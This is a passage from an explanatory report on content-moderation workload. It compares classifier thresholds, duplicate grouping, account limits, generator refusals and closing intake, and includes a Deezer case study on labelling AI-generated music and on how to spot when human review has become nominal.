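An overloaded team can find more violations with a stricter threshold than with a looser one. If the whole service has grown fourfold after two years, it produces 40,000 violations a day. At the looser setting, the classifier flags 36,000 of them, but a team that reads a random 47% of the queue finds only about 17,000. At the stricter setting, it flags 30,000, and the team has time to review them all. Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first at the looser setting would have much the same effect. However, at the stricter setting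 reviewers never see the other 10,000 violations, including new kinds that the classifier scores low.

The relief is temporary because the smaller queue keeps doubling. Any measure that halves the load once gives this operator about 22 months before the team falls behind again. The stricter threshold cuts flags by three-quarters, which gives the operator about 44 months.

Grouping duplicates also gives a one-time reduction in workload. If only 38% of flagged items were unique, as in the files sent to NCMEC, the team could keep up for about two years and seven months. The reduction is likely to be smaller for generated pictures because fewer of them are copies.

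Limits on how much each account may generate or upload can slow the growth in review load. If the limit stops flags per account from rising and the number of accounts grows by 30% a year, the load also grows by 30%, less than the team's 37.5%. The limit also restricts legitimate heavy users, such as a retailer that needs 5,000 product pictures, so the operator may need to exempt businesses it has verified. Offenders can evade the limit by opening more accounts. Complaints should have no such limit, or a woman who finds 200 copies of an intimate picture of herself might be able to report only 20.

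When the model refuses a request, the harmful item is never made, so nobody has to review it. To keep the load within this team's capacity, the generator would have to produce about 31% fewer flagged items per request each year. Stricter refusals also block more acceptable requests, and they don't help a platform whose users upload pictures from other companies' generators. A person still needs to look at some refused requests, because an attempt to generate child abuse material may itself warrant a report.

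An operator can also make submitters do more of the checking, as Wikipedia has. This works best when submitters know something the reviewer doesn't, such as where a claim came from or whether the person in a picture agreed to it. A checkbox labelled "I have checked this" achieves little because a careless user will tick it. Asking for the page number behind each citation is better, because finding it takes some effort and a reviewer can check it quickly. The extra work may, however, make honest newcomers give up.

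Closing intake is the most drastic response. An image service might suspend edits to photographs of people while it clears a backlog, or a publisher might stop accepting drafts for a month. This protects the reviewers but also denies the service to every honest user. An operator shouldn't close its channel for complaints about intimate images, because the people in them would have no way to report them to the operator, and the legal deadlines would still apply.

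Several modest measures together can keep the number of flags within the team's capacity for a while. Suppose that after two years grouping removes 20% of the flags, account limits remove 25% of the rest, and automatic labels deal with 25% of what remains. The team then has about 196,000 flags a day and can review 205,900. A year later it can review only 72% of the flags it receives, unless the operator has also slowed the growth in volume. Giving language models the first review could reduce the load further, with the risks described earlier.

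### Deezer: labelling without individual review

The music service Deezer uses software to label fully AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Listening to one minute of each would take 250 reviewers on shift every day, so Deezer would have to employ about 350, before allowing for leave.

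Automatic labelling suits this case because Deezer only has to decide whether a machine made a song, not whether the song is harmful. Most mistakes are also reversible. A musician whose song is wrongly labelled loses listeners for a time, but Deezer can remove the label and recommend the song again. A person should decide complaints about wrong labels, since a new artist could lose much of their audience because of one.

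AI tracks account for only 1–3% of listening on Deezer. This doesn't show how well the exclusion works, because few people might have played them even without it. Up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, so Deezer also has to detect false plays, which a label doesn't prevent.

As noted earlier, labels and reduced distribution do much less for people shown in sexual images.

### Signs that review has become nominal

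Reviewers who can't keep up may decide faster, let cases expire or approve nearly everything. A manager who looks only at the number of closed cases could mistake this for success.

Decision times are easiest to interpret alongside the length of the material. A 1,500-word conversation takes six minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so reviewers who typically decide such cases in 90 seconds are probably reading no more than a quarter of each one. Shorter times can also come from better tools or easier cases, so the operator should check whether reviewers still catch as many planted violations as before. The 20% annual gain in speed in the projection needs the same check.

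An operator should count expired cases separately from decisions. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, reviewers decide 470 within a day, and the system closes the other 530 unread. The operator could truthfully say that reviewers made every decision within 24 hours, even though most reports never received one.

A high approval rate is suspicious only if it is higher than the share of items that follow the rules. At the looser threshold, about 8% of flagged items break a rule, so accurate reviewers would approve about 92%. If they approve 99%, they are catching at most about one violation in eight. In a random audit of unflagged items, an approval rate of 99.99% could be correct.

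Nominal review can also have legal consequences. A newspaper whose editors no longer have time to check the facts in its AI summaries can't rely on the EU's exemption for reviewed text, so it should label them as AI-generated.
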